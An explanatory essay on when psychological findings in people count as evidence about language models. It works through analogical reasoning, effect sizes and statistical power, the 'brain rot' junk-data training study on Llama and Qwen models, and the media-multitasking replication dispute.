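# Judging whether a human cognitive finding is evidence about a language model

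## What is claimed when a human finding is cited about a language model

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Researchers who study these models often cite a psychological effect in people as a reason to expect a similar effect in a model, or to explain something a model already does. An October 2025 paper, "LLMs Can Get 'Brain Rot'!", cited research linking media multitasking (using several media at once) to distractibility in people, though the link shrank or vanished in later studies.

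A human finding is an effect or association that researchers have reported in people, whether or not it has held up. Citing one in an argument about a language model can serve quite different purposes, some of which require far better evidence than others.

### Training and context

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that the program uses to turn input text into a prediction. Training sets the weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a typical sequence. The first stage is pre-training on web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing, all cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to raise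 the probability of the token that actually came next. The developers trained the largest model, which has about 379 billion weights, on 15.1 trillion tokens in this way, then on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text with the same objective. After that, they trained it on tasks such as search and tool use, where a program scored each attempt and training made successful attempts more likely.

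Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights can continue training it. Continual pretraining is further next-word training of an already trained model on new text, and it is the usual way to find out how particular text affects a model. A training effect is a lasting change in behaviour that comes from changing the weights.

Text can also influence a model without changing its weights. The context is everything in the model's current input, such as the user's question, the conversation so far, or a pasted document. *Infinite-Parameter LLMs* (Hernández-Lobato, 2026) describes the conventional arrangement, in which the weights stay frozen after training and anything a user supplies disappears when the request ends. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people keep their old memories but cannot form new ones.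 An in-context effect is a change in behaviour that comes from text in the input and is gone in a fresh conversation. The distinction between context and weights is becoming less clear. *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) surveys methods that add stored memories to a working model as extra parameters. But Google Research's *The sleep framework*, from October 2026, still describes deployed models as largely static.

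The distinction matters because the same text can have very different effects in context and in training. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) used one-sentence descriptions of invented celebrities. For some of them, the name always came before the description, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. With the whole dataset in its context, the model scored close to perfect. After simple fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) on the same sentences, its accuracy was near zero. The gap was smaller when the facts belonged to a larger web of related facts, and it closed when the researchers added inferences that a model had drawn in context to the training text. Even so, an in-context effect is not good evidence for a training effect, or the reverse.

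Unlike language models, people have no clean split between context and training. Someone who reads a page of gossip holds it in mind for a while and is also very slightly changed by it in the long term. So anyone who cites a human finding about a language model has to decide whether it applies to context or to training. An experiment in which people read something and take a test ten minutes later looks more like context, and a questionnaire about years of habits looks more like training, though neither match is exact.

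### Effect size, power and replication

Psychologists measure the same trait with many different tests, so they often report the difference between two groups in standard deviations instead of raw points. Cohen's d is the usual measure of effect size:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / S, where S = √[((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)]

Here M₁ and M₂ are the group means, s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations, n₁ and n₂ the group sizes, and S the pooled standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary within the groups. Gallardo‐Gómez, Richardson and Dwan (2024), in *Standardized mean differences in meta‐analysis*, work through figures from a trial with older hospital patients. One group of 125 averaged 3.2 on a scale of physical function, with a standard deviation of 2.5. The other group of 125 averaged 3.8, with a standard deviation of 2.9. The pooled standard deviation is 2.707, so d is −0.6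 / 2.707, or −0.22. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average patient in the lower group would outscore about 41% of the higher group. If the groups did not differ, that figure would be 50%.

By the psychologist Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a moderate one and 0.8 a large one. Gallardo‐Gómez and colleagues note that some methodologists dislike the rule because the importance of a difference depends on what is being measured. Many papers instead report Hedges' g, which is d multiplied by 1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9) because d runs slightly high in small samples. With ten people in each group, the correction lowers d by about 4%.

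A d of 0.5 in people and a d of 0.5 in models may describe effects of different sizes. In the hospital trial, d is the effect divided by how much patients differ from one another. If researchers compute d over repeated runs of a few models, they divide by how much the runs differ, which may be very little.

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the true d is 0.2, a study needs roughly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result (conventionally, one so extreme that chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time). With 20 people in each group, the chance is about 10%. In a study that small, an observed d also has to reach about 0.64 to be significant, so any significant result in the right direction exaggerates the true effect at least threefold.

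That is one reason why replication, running a study again with new participants, often produces a smaller effect than the original, especially when the original study was small and its result striking. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. This greatly reduces noise, but it can't restore the missing results of unpublished studies. If journals mainly publish the small studies that crossed the significance threshold, the average will be exaggerated too.

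### The form of an analogical argument

Applying a finding about people to a language model requires an argument by analogy. Philosophers call people the source in this argument and the model the target. Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) sets out the form: the source and the target are alike in certain known respects; the source has some further feature; therefore the target has that feature too, or one like it. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and the support for it can range from very strong to none.

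In the 1960s the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed writing such arguments as a table with two columns. An argument of Thomas Reid's from 1785, that there might be life on other planets, looks like this:

| Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|
| orbits the sun | orbits the sun |
| has a moon | has moons |
| turns on its axis | turns on its axis |
| is subject to gravity | is subject to gravity |
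| supports life | may support life (the inference) |

Each row shows a likeness or a difference between the two systems, and each column shows how features are related within one system, such as whether having a moon has anything to do with supporting life. John Maynard Keynes had earlier named the kinds of row. The known similarities are the positive analogy, the known differences are the negative analogy, and the features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target are the neutral analogy. The feature in the conclusion always belongs to the neutral analogy.

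Counting the ways a language model resembles a person does not show whether a human finding applies to the model, because the similarities may have nothing to do with the effect in question. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", among swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but it doesn't follow that congruent line segments do. Similarly, a language model learns from examples, contains a network of connected units and writes fluent English, as a person does, but a list of such similarities could be just as irrelevant to the effect, however long it is.

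Hesse therefore required a causal connection, within the source, between the known similarities and the inferred feature. She also rejected analogies whose target is known to lack an essential property or cause found in the source. The theory of heat once relied on an analogy with fluid flow, which became unacceptable by her standard when heat, unlike a fluid, was found not to be conserved. Bartha thinks the causal requirement is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that metal points would attract lightning, because they attracted the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory and lightning resembled that fluid in twelve other ways. His argument was reasonable even though he knew of only a strong correlation, not a causal link, between those similarities and the attraction to points.

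Bartha's own version has two requirements. The first, which he calls prior association, is that the source must contain a clear connection between the known similarities and the inferred feature. The second, potential for generalisation, is that there must be some reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no critical difference that rules it out.

A disputed human finding fails the requirement of prior association. If nobody can say whether people who do a certain thing become more distractible, the left-hand column contains no connection to carry over to the model, however alike people and models are. For a language model, potential for generalisation depends mostly on whether there is a shared process, meaning a causal process that produces the effect in people and also operates in the model.

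### Suggesting, predicting and interpreting

The least demanding use of a human finding is to suggest a hypothesis. Behrouz and colleagues designed a "sleep" phase for language models, inspired by the widely held theory that sleep helps people turn fragile recent memories into stable ones. One part of the phase moves knowledge from the fast-changing parts of the network into newly activated weights that change more slowly. In another part, which they call dreaming, the model generates practice text and trains on it. Tests on tasks such as absorbing new facts and learning continually supported the method. If neuroscientists overturned the theory of sleep and memory, the method would work just as well, because all of its support comes from experiments on models.

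A human finding cited only as a suggestion about a language model only has to be interesting enough to be worth testing. A bad suggestion still wastes time, though. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as something like tuning forks and spent years looking for harmonic patterns in the light atoms give off. Quantum theory later explained that light in an entirely different way.

Citing a human finding as a prediction requires much more. The claim is then that the finding makes an effect in a model more probable than it would otherwise be, before anyone has tested the model. This holds only if the effect in people is real and the model shares the process behind it, so doubt about either weakens the prediction. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has an 80% chance of showing the effect if the human effect is real and the process is shared, and a 20% chance otherwise.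 With 90% confidence in the human finding, and an even chance of a shared process if it is real, the probability is 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.2, or 47%. If confidence in the human finding drops to 30%, the probability falls to 29%. If that confidence stays at 90% but the chance of a shared process is only 5%, the probability is 23%, barely above the 20% baseline.

Bartha raises a further difficulty with treating an analogy as evidence in this way. The facts behind the analogy are usually already known, so there is nothing new to update on. One solution is to use the analogy to set the starting probability, then update that probability with results from experiments on the model.

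Interpretation starts with an effect already observed in a model and uses a human finding to say what kind of effect it is. Calling a drop in a model's scores distractibility, in the sense in which people are distractible, is a claim about its cause. The human finding can explain the drop only if the effect is real in people and the process behind it is also at work in the model. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, argue that matching behaviour does not by itself identify a mechanism, since two systems can produce similar outputs by different computations. They want researchers to state which model output stands for which human measure, to use test conditions that separate rival explanations, and to compare altered versions of a model to see which features the effect depends on. Interpretation is also the easiest use to slip into,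 because the result is already there and the human finding offers a familiar name for it.

### From models back to people

Some arguments instead draw conclusions about people from effects in models. In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) describes one broad version, the belief that human thought works like a language model, and objects that similar language does not imply a similar cognitive architecture. A more practical version substitutes models for human participants in psychology experiments. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that when researchers reworded moral scenarios, the models' answers did not consistently agree with human answers, and concludes that such models need to be validated again for every new research question.

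The reverse inference, from a model to people, needs its own evidence, and mixing it with the forward inference can easily lead to circular reasoning. For example, someone might cite a shaky human finding to interpret a model's falling scores, and someone else might then cite those scores as support for the human finding, even though neither step produced new evidence about people.

### What a judge has to ask

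Six questions apply when a finding is cited for prediction or interpretation. Their order matters because a bad answer to an early question leaves little reason to ask the rest. When a finding is cited only as a suggestion, one can go directly to the last question.

1. What corresponds to what? The argument should say which human experience stands for which text, which human trait stands for which model score, and whether the claim concerns a training effect or an in-context effect.
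2. Is the human effect real, and how large is it once bigger studies and replications are in?
3. Do the tests correspond? A benchmark for models may share a name with a human test and measure something else.
4. What else could explain the model's behaviour? One standing possibility is extrapolation from training text, where a model gives a human-like response because the text it learned from describes how people respond.
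5. Do people and the model share the process that produces the effect?
6. Does the analogy predict something about the model that rival explanations do not, and does it then happen?

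## Writing out the analogy: the "brain rot" study

"Brain rot" is a popular name for the mental dulling that people supposedly suffer from too much trivial online content. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) asked whether something similar happens to language models in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*. They gave four models further training on junk posts from Twitter (now X). The models' scores fell, and training on better text afterwards did not fully restore them.

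The comparison is hard to judge in that form because "brain rot" combines an activity, a kind of content, a loss of ability and a theory of how one leads to another. The first step is to separate these in a table like Hesse's, with one column for models, filled in from the experiment, and one for people, filled in from the human studies the team cited. The rows are the cause, the exposure, the outcome, the mechanism and the persistence of the effect. Each entry should be something researchers did or measured, such as "percentage correct on 1,172 science questions", rather than "reasoning", which would look the same in both columns whatever the tests were.

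### What the models trained on

The team took a million public posts from 2021 to 2023 and picked out junk in two ways. The first, M1 or "engagement degree", used length and engagement and ignored content. Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. Control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. Only about 3% of the posts were that popular and about 1% were that long, so M1 compares two unusual kinds of post.

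The second way, M2 or "semantic quality", used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label posts. It labelled a post as junk for traits such as conspiracy theories, clickbait or boasting about exotic holidays, and as high quality for accuracy, analysis or educational value. On a sample of posts, its labels agreed with those of three human annotators 76% of the time. Random labels in the same proportions would have agreed about 53% of the time, so M2 is a fairly noisy measure.

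Each set of posts came to 1.22 million tokens. The first stage of training for the largest K2-Horizon model used about twelve million times as much. The researchers mixed junk and control posts in five proportions, from no junk to all junk, and ran continual pretraining on each mixture, going through the posts three times.

They then gave every model a round of instruction tuning, which is training on example requests paired with good answers. Next-word training on tweets makes a model worse at following instructions, and without this step that would show up in test scores as a loss of ability. On RULER, a set of tasks that involve finding things in long texts, one model scored 29.6 after training on junk posts and 80.7 after training on control posts. Instruction tuning raised those scores to 71.8 and 90.9.

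That model was Meta's Llama3 8B, which has eight billion weights. The other three are from Alibaba's Qwen family and have between half a billion and seven billion weights.

### How far the scores fell

The main reasoning test was ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. (One table in the paper mistakenly describes a different test, also called ARC, made of visual puzzles.) The models answered both directly and with a prompt to think step by step ("chain of thought"). In common word extraction, one of the RULER tasks, the model has to find the most frequent words in a long list. Under M1, replacing all the control posts with junk changed the scores, out of 100, as follows.

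| Model | ARC-Challenge, chain of thought | RULER, all tasks | RULER, common words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 8B | 72.1 → 57.2 | 89.7 → 71.0 | 83.7 → 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.0 → 83.5 | 92.9 → 88.6 | 91.0 → 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 38.1 → 31.4 | 67.8 → 47.6 | 47.5 → 33.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 → 86.4 | 94.1 → 93.3 | 99.7 → 99.1 |

These figures come from a revision of October 2026. An earlier version, *LLMs Can Get “Brain Rot”!*, reported control scores for Llama of 74.9 on the science questions and 84.4 on the common-word task. It used a looser control group, which allowed posts with up to 500 likes and other reactions, and it dated the posts to 2010.

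Llama was by far the most sensitive of the larger models, and Qwen3 4B barely changed on the long-text tasks. Llama also became more willing to comply with harmful requests, and its answers to a personality test shifted. Its score on the science questions fell as the share of junk rose, from 71.2 with 20% junk to 69.3 with 50% and 64.1 with 80%. With M2, the score did not fall consistently as the share of junk rose. Pure M2 junk lowered it from 76.6 to 67.7, but with 80% junk it was 77.6, slightly higher than with none.

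The team summarizes the effects as a Hedges' g above 0.3, computed over the four models. Each "group" is therefore four scores, and the standard deviation reflects how much the models differ from one another. On the science questions, the smallest model scores 38 and the best scores 90. With chain of thought, the mean on these questions falls from 72.1 to 64.6 and the pooled standard deviation is 24.9, so g is about 0.26. (Without chain of thought, it is about 0.48.) Leaving out the smallest model raises g from 0.26 to 0.47, although the average drop barely changes, from 7.5 points to 7.8. Because g depends so heavily on which models are in the sample, the raw drops are more informative. All four models did worse after junk on every measure in the table, but three of them come from one developer, so this is weak evidence about how a fifth would respond.

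The revision also added two comparisons for Llama that considerably change how the results should be interpreted. One used C4, a large collection of cleaned-up web pages, and the other used randomly chosen tweets. Both matched the junk data in number of tokens and training procedure.

| Llama3 8B after training on | ARC-Challenge, chain of thought | RULER, all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| instruction examples only | 77.2 | 93.9 |
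| M1 control posts | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| C4 web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 |
| random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 |
| M1 junk posts | 57.2 | 71.0 |

Training on clean web pages produced about half of the total drop on the science questions, and training on random tweets produced about three quarters of the drop on RULER. Junk still did the most damage on both tests, so the controls don't account for the whole drop, but much of it comes from continual pretraining in general or from tweets in general. A 70-billion-weight version of Llama3 also fell from 57.8 to 52.7 on ARC-Challenge after training on junk, but the team reports no control condition for it, so it is hard to tell how much of that drop the junk itself caused.

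### Length, popularity and skipped reasoning

M1 combines popularity and length, so Xing and colleagues also tested each alone on Llama. On the science questions, Llama scored 16.6 points lower after training on popular posts than on unpopular ones, and 10 points lower after training on short posts than on long ones. The effect of popularity alone was slightly larger than the 14.9-point effect of the full M1 definition. On RULER, length had the larger effect, at 16.9 points compared with 13.7 for popularity.

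A model trains on the text of a post without its like count, so popularity can affect the model only through the post's wording or subject matter. The researchers compared the M1 junk with the control set and found that the junk contained more negative sentiment, more anger and more first-person pronouns. It was also less repetitive, which rules out duplication as the cause. They call these differences "potential mediators rather than evidence of formal causal mediation", which is fair because they did not test the effect of changing any of these features on its own.

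The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to sort Llama's wrong answers to the science questions by type. Most showed what they call thought-skipping, meaning that the model answered without any reasoning, reasoned without a plan, or left its plan unfinished. After the model trained on M1 junk, thought-skipping accounted for 86.6% of the errors. Answers with no reasoning made up 74.8% of the errors in one breakdown, though the main text puts the figure at 84%. After the model trained on posts chosen only for being short, thought-skipping accounted for 66.2% of the errors, and answers with no reasoning for 29.8%.

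The team's explanation is that the junk posts are short and fragmentary, so the model learns to reply briefly and leave out the steps. The scores fit this fairly well. On the science questions, Llama trained on junk scored 4.6 points lower than Llama trained on the control posts when answering directly, and 14.9 points lower when using a chain of thought. Most of the loss therefore appears only when the model has to write out its reasoning, although the 4.6-point drop suggests that brevity isn't the only cause.

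A student who keeps glancing at a phone may skip steps in a science problem because the phone distracts them. The student's answers could look much like those of these models, which also skip steps, but nothing in the models' training corresponds to the distraction.

### How much came back

The researchers tried several repairs on the Llama model that had trained on pure M1 junk. Asking it to criticise and revise its own answers made its errors more frequent. Criticism from GPT-4o-mini worked much better, and after six rounds the rate of thought-skipping was close to that of the original model. This doesn't show that the ability had been there all along, because GPT-4o-mini also pointed out factual and logical mistakes.

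Further training only partly reversed the decline. The team increased the instruction examples from 5,000 to 50,000, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk data. The best repaired models were still 17.3 points from the original on the science questions, 9 on RULER and 17.4 on a test of harmful requests, compared with about 20, 23 and 27 points for the junk-trained model in the main results. More next-word training, on C4 or on the control posts, helped less than instruction tuning.

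Xing and colleagues conclude that the effect is "deeply internalized". They have good evidence of a training effect that outlasts ordinary retraining, but full recovery is a harsh standard. Training on C4 lowered a healthy model's score on the science questions by more than ten points, so it would have been surprising if the same material had fully restored a damaged model. A better target would be the score of a model trained on the control posts and then given the same repairs, because any remaining gap would be due to the junk.

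### The human studies behind the name

The paper's sources on people are a mixed group, and they do different jobs in the argument.

Firth and colleagues (2019) reviewed how the internet may be changing human cognition. The 2025 version of the "brain rot" paper cited their review for the general claim that internet addiction affects attention, memory and social cognition, but the revision cites it only on social cognition. In both versions, the review helps motivate the experiment by suggesting a hypothesis.

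Ra and colleagues (2018) found that 15- and 16-year-olds who used digital media more often were more likely to later report symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Moisala and colleagues (2016) reported that media multitasking was associated with distractibility in adolescents and young adults, a finding that has since run into problems. Both papers appear in an appendix that begins by saying the work "is inspired by the psychological findings". This again uses the findings only as a suggestion, but the appendix then goes slightly further. It quotes Ra and colleagues on an "association", and in the next sentence gives "one reason for the impact", which implies causation.

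Satici and colleagues (2023) surveyed people in Turkey about doomscrolling, the habit of continually reading bad news. The "brain rot" team relies on this survey more than on the other human studies. They use it to justify choosing Twitter, because 65.3% of the participants were on the platform, and to interpret the changes in Llama's neuroticism and agreeableness scores, which they call "consistent with human Brain Rot". However, the earlier version of their paper says the survey linked heavy use to four traits, including lower extraversion and lower conscientiousness. As the share of M1 junk rose from 0 to 100%, Llama's extraversion score went up by about ten points and its conscientiousness score hardly moved. Two matches out of four is weak support for the interpretation, and there is also the question of what such scores measure in a model.

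No study in the list serves as a prediction in the strict sense, because the team never says how likely or how large an effect in models should be, given the human evidence. They come closest in the introduction, where they write that models learn from "very similar Internet data", so it is natural to ask whether brain rot can emerge in them too. That is reason enough to run the experiment, but expecting a particular result would require a process that people and models share. Similar data doesn't establish one, since a person and a spam filter can go through the same emails in different ways.

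Much of the paper's interpretation comes from its vocabulary rather than from argument. The paper describes lower scores as "cognitive decline", thought-skipping as a "lesion" and retraining as "healing". The team says that "we translate insights from human cognition to LLM cognition", but human terms can be applied to a model whether or not the causes are the same. The team says little about causes beyond remarking that a model's parameters and attention mechanisms can be "distorted by certain data patterns". Attention in a language model is a calculation that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one. The fact that it shares a name with human attention is not evidence that the two work the same way.

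### Filling in the table

With both halves in view, the rows look like this.

| | People, in the cited studies | Models, in the experiment | How well they fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Habits of media use that people choose or drift into | Next-word training on posts that researchers chose | Poorly: the model has no habit |
| Exposure | Reported frequency of use, doomscrolling, or use of several media at once | 1.22 million tokens of posts, three times over | Loosely for scrolling, not at all for multitasking |
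| Outcome | Distractibility, attention symptoms, distress, personality | Scores on science questions, long-text tasks, harmful requests and a personality test | Unclear until someone compares the tests |
| Mechanism | Unsettled; information overload is one suggestion | Unsettled; a learned habit of brevity probably contributes | No shared process identified |
| Persistence | The surveys did not test what happens when people cut back | Partial recovery after retraining | No comparison possible |
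| Type of evidence | Mostly correlations | An experiment with assigned text | Different |

The cause row matters because engagement is part of the cause in people but has no counterpart in training. The team defines junk as content that holds people's attention in a trivial way, and starts from the idea that brain rot is a consequence of internet addiction. An engaging post keeps someone scrolling, so they see more posts and do less of other things. Training shows the model every post three times, however engaging it is, and the model cannot stop early or seek out more.

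Whether the exposure row matches depends on which human study fills the left-hand cell. Satici's doomscrollers at least read long runs of posts, much as the models did. The people in Moisala's study differed in how often they used several media at the same time, for example by texting while watching television. That habit is separate from the quality of the content, since someone can text through excellent television or give silly tweets their full attention for hours. The models took in one stream of text, and the junk and control conditions differed in the length, popularity and tone of the posts. A fairer test of the multitasking analogy would train one model on documents that cut back and forth between several sources, and another on the same documents left whole. The experiment included no comparison like this, so the row is a clear mismatch for the multitasking finding.

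The analogy between a person's dose and a model's is also weaker than it sounds. For a person, more exposure means more hours, but a model's dose also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each batch of text moves the weights. At a tenth of the usual learning rate, the RULER gap between junk and control shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3. At ten times the usual rate, even training on the control posts lowered the score to 40.3.

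The last row was not among the original five, but any table like this should have it. Xing and colleagues decided which model got which posts, so they can attribute the difference between two models to the posts, even though the posts differed in several ways at once. Nobody assigned the teenagers in Ra's study their level of media use, so heavy use might harm attention, restless people might seek out more media, or something else might lead to both. The evidence of a cause is therefore much better for the models than for the people. This is awkward for an analogy meant to run from people to models, because Bartha requires a clear connection within the source, which he calls prior association, and here the connection is clearest in the target.

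### From pilot study to headline

The team submitted the earlier version to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling later accepted the paper. The team made its claims more cautious in the revision. They added "A Pilot Study on Twitter/X" to the title. In the 2025 abstract, they called data quality "a causal driver" of declining ability, but in the revised one they write that social effects of data "could be" one. They also changed a heading from the claim that junk "effectively results in" cognitive decline to the claim that the two are associated, which is, if anything, too cautious for a controlled experiment. Finally, they limited the findings to Twitter posts and the models tested.

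The publicity, by contrast, stressed the likeness to humans from the start. The project's web page, *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, said the idea "isn't just a catchy metaphor" and compared continual pretraining to the way people absorb online content. Within days of the paper's first appearance, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Just like humans, AI can get ‘brain rot’ from low-quality text*, told Fortune readers that "the same phenomenon" could affect AI models. Texas A&M Stories' *AI models can get brain rot, too* (2026) appeared a week after the revision. According to this university press release, the researchers had hypothesised that models would be susceptible to brain rot "in the same way humans are". This wording turns a suggestion into a prediction that assumes a shared process. The release also repeated the 2010 date and the old rule for control posts. In November, The Good Men Project's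 *AI Can Get ‘Brain Rot’ Like Humans Do* (2026) brought the story to a wider public and put the comparison in its headline.

The Decoder's headline, *Junk data from X makes large language models lose reasoning skills*, reported the result without comparing models to humans. Saying "like humans do" also presupposes that humans get brain rot, and science journalists were still asking whether that was true. In *The truth about brain rot, according to science*, Hulick (2026) wrote for Science News that overusing digital devices may well be harmful, especially to mental health, but left open whether being online too much "truly" rots the brain.

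## Checking the human evidence: the media-multitasking dispute

The "brain rot" paper took the link between media multitasking and distractibility from Moisala and colleagues. Research on that link began with experiments at Stanford University in 2009 and has since included replications, rival reviews, several meta-analyses and a 2026 proposal for measuring attention differently. Both sides have published enough numbers for an outsider to redo the important calculations, so the dispute is a good example of how to check any human finding.

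### The Stanford experiments

In *Cognitive control in media multitaskers*, Ophir, Nass and Wagner (2009) compared people who often use several media at once with people who rarely do. They wrote a questionnaire about 12 media, including television, email, music and text messages. For each pairing, people report how often they use the second medium while using the first. "Never" scores 0, "sometimes" 0.33, "often" 0.67 and "almost always" 1. The Media Multitasking Index (MMI) combines the answers:

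MMI = Σ (mᵢ × hᵢ) / H

Here mᵢ is a person's total score for pairings in which medium i is the main one, hᵢ is the hours per week they spend on that medium, and H is the total hours for all 12. Suppose someone watches television for 20 hours a week, often while texting (0.67) and sometimes while browsing (0.33), so m is 1 for television. They also listen to music for 10 hours, almost always while texting and browsing (1 each), so m is 2 for music. If these are their only main media, their MMI is (1 × 20 + 2 × 10) / 30, or 1.33. The score is roughly the number of other media in use during a typical media hour. It doesn't depend on total time, so someone who texts while watching television for one hour a day can have the same MMI as someone who does it for sixteen.

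According to National Geographic's *Information overload*, the researchers drew their groups from 262 students. They classed students who scored at least one standard deviation above the mean as heavy multitaskers and those at least one below it as light multitaskers, and they left out the rest. One experiment had 19 heavy and 22 light multitaskers, and the others had 15 of each.

Four computer tests produced the main results. In the change-detection test, two red bars flash for a tenth of a second, sometimes among two, four or six blue ones. About a second later the bars reappear, and the person says whether a red one has turned. In the AX test, letters appear one at a time, with white letters between the red ones as distractions. The person presses one key for a red X if the last red letter was an A, and another key for everything else. The N-back test also shows a series of letters, and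 the person looks for any letter that matches the one two places earlier, or three in the harder version. In the switching test, a cue tells the person whether to judge a number (odd or even) or a letter (vowel or consonant). People are usually slower just after a switch, and the extra time is called the switch cost.

Heavy multitaskers' memory for the red bars worsened as the number of blue bars rose, but light multitaskers' memory did not. Heavy multitaskers were also slower in the AX test when it included distracting letters, and their false alarms rose more steeply as the N-back test got harder. They were slower even at switching, the one thing they might have been expected to do well. "We kept looking for what they're better at, and we didn't find it," Ophir told Stanford Report (2009), the university's news service. The same article included the line "Everything distracts them".

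Wiradhany and Nieuwenstein (2017), two psychologists at the University of Groningen, later tried to replicate these results. In *Cognitive control in media multitaskers* (the title begins with the same words as the original), they identified seven findings on which the Stanford conclusion depended. These findings had an average effect size of d = 0.95, which is large by Cohen's rule of thumb.

The effect is that large partly because the comparison leaves out students with middling MMI scores. If MMI scores follow a bell curve, the heavy and light groups are on average about three standard deviations apart, so even a modest relationship between multitasking and distractibility produces a large difference between them. A d of 0.95 between such groups corresponds to a correlation of about 0.30 across all students, so multitasking would account for about 9% of the variation in distractibility.

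The Stanford team also ran tests that their paper barely discusses. They mentioned finding no significant difference on a stop-signal test, which measures how well people can cancel a response they have already begun. They reported no analysis of a Stroop test (naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour), a second switching test, or the effect of distractors in the change-detection trials with four or six red bars. There may be ordinary reasons for this, such as lack of space, but seven positive results from a larger set of tests are weaker evidence than seven out of seven.

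### Two small replications

Wiradhany and Nieuwenstein obtained the original test programs and ran two replications, one with 23 students in Indonesia and one with 30 in the Netherlands. They used the top and bottom quarters of the MMI scores as their heavy and light groups. The table gives the effect sizes (d) for the seven findings. Positive values mean heavy multitaskers did worse.

| Finding | Stanford | Indonesia | Netherlands |
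|---|---|---|---|
| Change detection: extra loss from distractors | 0.68 | −0.21 | 0.43 |
| AX test: slower to a red X after a red A | 1.19 | 0.32 | 1.26 (significant) |
| AX test: slower to a red X after another red letter | 1.19 | 0.79 (significant) | 0.48 |
| N-back: extra false alarms in the harder version | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Switching: slower after a switch | 0.97 | 0.84 (significant) | 0.66 (significant) |
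| Switching: slower when the task repeats | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Switching: larger switch cost | 0.96 | 1.35 (significant) | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

Five of the 14 results were significant. The researchers also calculated Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 6 in favour of an effect means the data are six times as probable if there is an effect, of a size the researchers specified as plausible beforehand, as they are if there is none. By a common convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence. Only two of the five significant results exceeded 3: the switch cost in Indonesia, at 20, and the slower response to a red X after a red A in the Netherlands, at 6.4. The Dutch result came from just 14 heavy and six light multitaskers, because the researchers had to drop ten people who seemed to have misunderstood the instructions.

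Only one of the other 12 results, the change-detection result in Indonesia, gave moderate support for there being no effect. The other 11 were indecisive. In the Indonesian study, the 95% confidence interval around each result also included the Stanford figure. These replications were no larger than the original experiments, so they had little chance of overturning the original findings.

Nearly all of the 14 differences were in the same direction as at Stanford, but they are closer to two pieces of evidence for the original finding than to 14, because the same people took all four tests in each replication. If the light group happened to include a few unusually quick students, it would come out ahead on most of the measures at once.

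### The sample the question needs

Wiradhany and Nieuwenstein reported an average power of 0.81 for their replications, so they expected at least five of the seven findings to be significant in each study. That figure holds only if the true effects were as large as those reported in 2009. If the original effects were exaggerated, as significant results from small samples tend to be, the real power was much lower.

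The required sample can be worked out from the standard error, which measures how far a result typically strays from the true value by chance. With n people in each group, the standard error of d is roughly √(2/n). A one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction, needs d to be at least 1.645 standard errors above zero. For an 80% chance of passing that line, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. So d must equal 2.486 × √(2/n), which gives:

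n = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / d² ≈ 12.37 / d²

| True effect (d) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.95, the Stanford average | 14 |
| 0.55, the average in Indonesia | 41 |
| 0.17 | 428 |
| 0.07 | 2,524 |

Wiradhany and Nieuwenstein estimate an effect size of 0.17 from all the studies they could find. They calculate that detecting an effect of that size with a one-sided test would take 428 people per group. A two-sided test would need about 543. In the Netherlands, 205 students completed the questionnaire and 30 of them took part in the laboratory tests. At that rate, filling two groups of 428 would take nearly 6,000 completed questionnaires.

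If the true d is 0.17, a simple comparison between groups as small as those in the replications has about a 10% chance of being significant, compared with 5% if there is no effect. If the true d is 0.55, the chance is 35 to 40%, which would produce about five successes in 14 attempts, matching the actual result. This agreement is partly circular because 0.55 comes from the same data, but five successes in 14 attempts are compatible with a fairly substantial effect.

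### Thirty-nine results and the missing ones

To get a better estimate, Wiradhany and Nieuwenstein combined their replications with 12 published studies, including the original Stanford study, for a total of 39 results. The average effect was d = 0.17 (one-sided p = 0.007), which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.31. Before any correction, there was an association, but it was less than a fifth of the size the Stanford study found.

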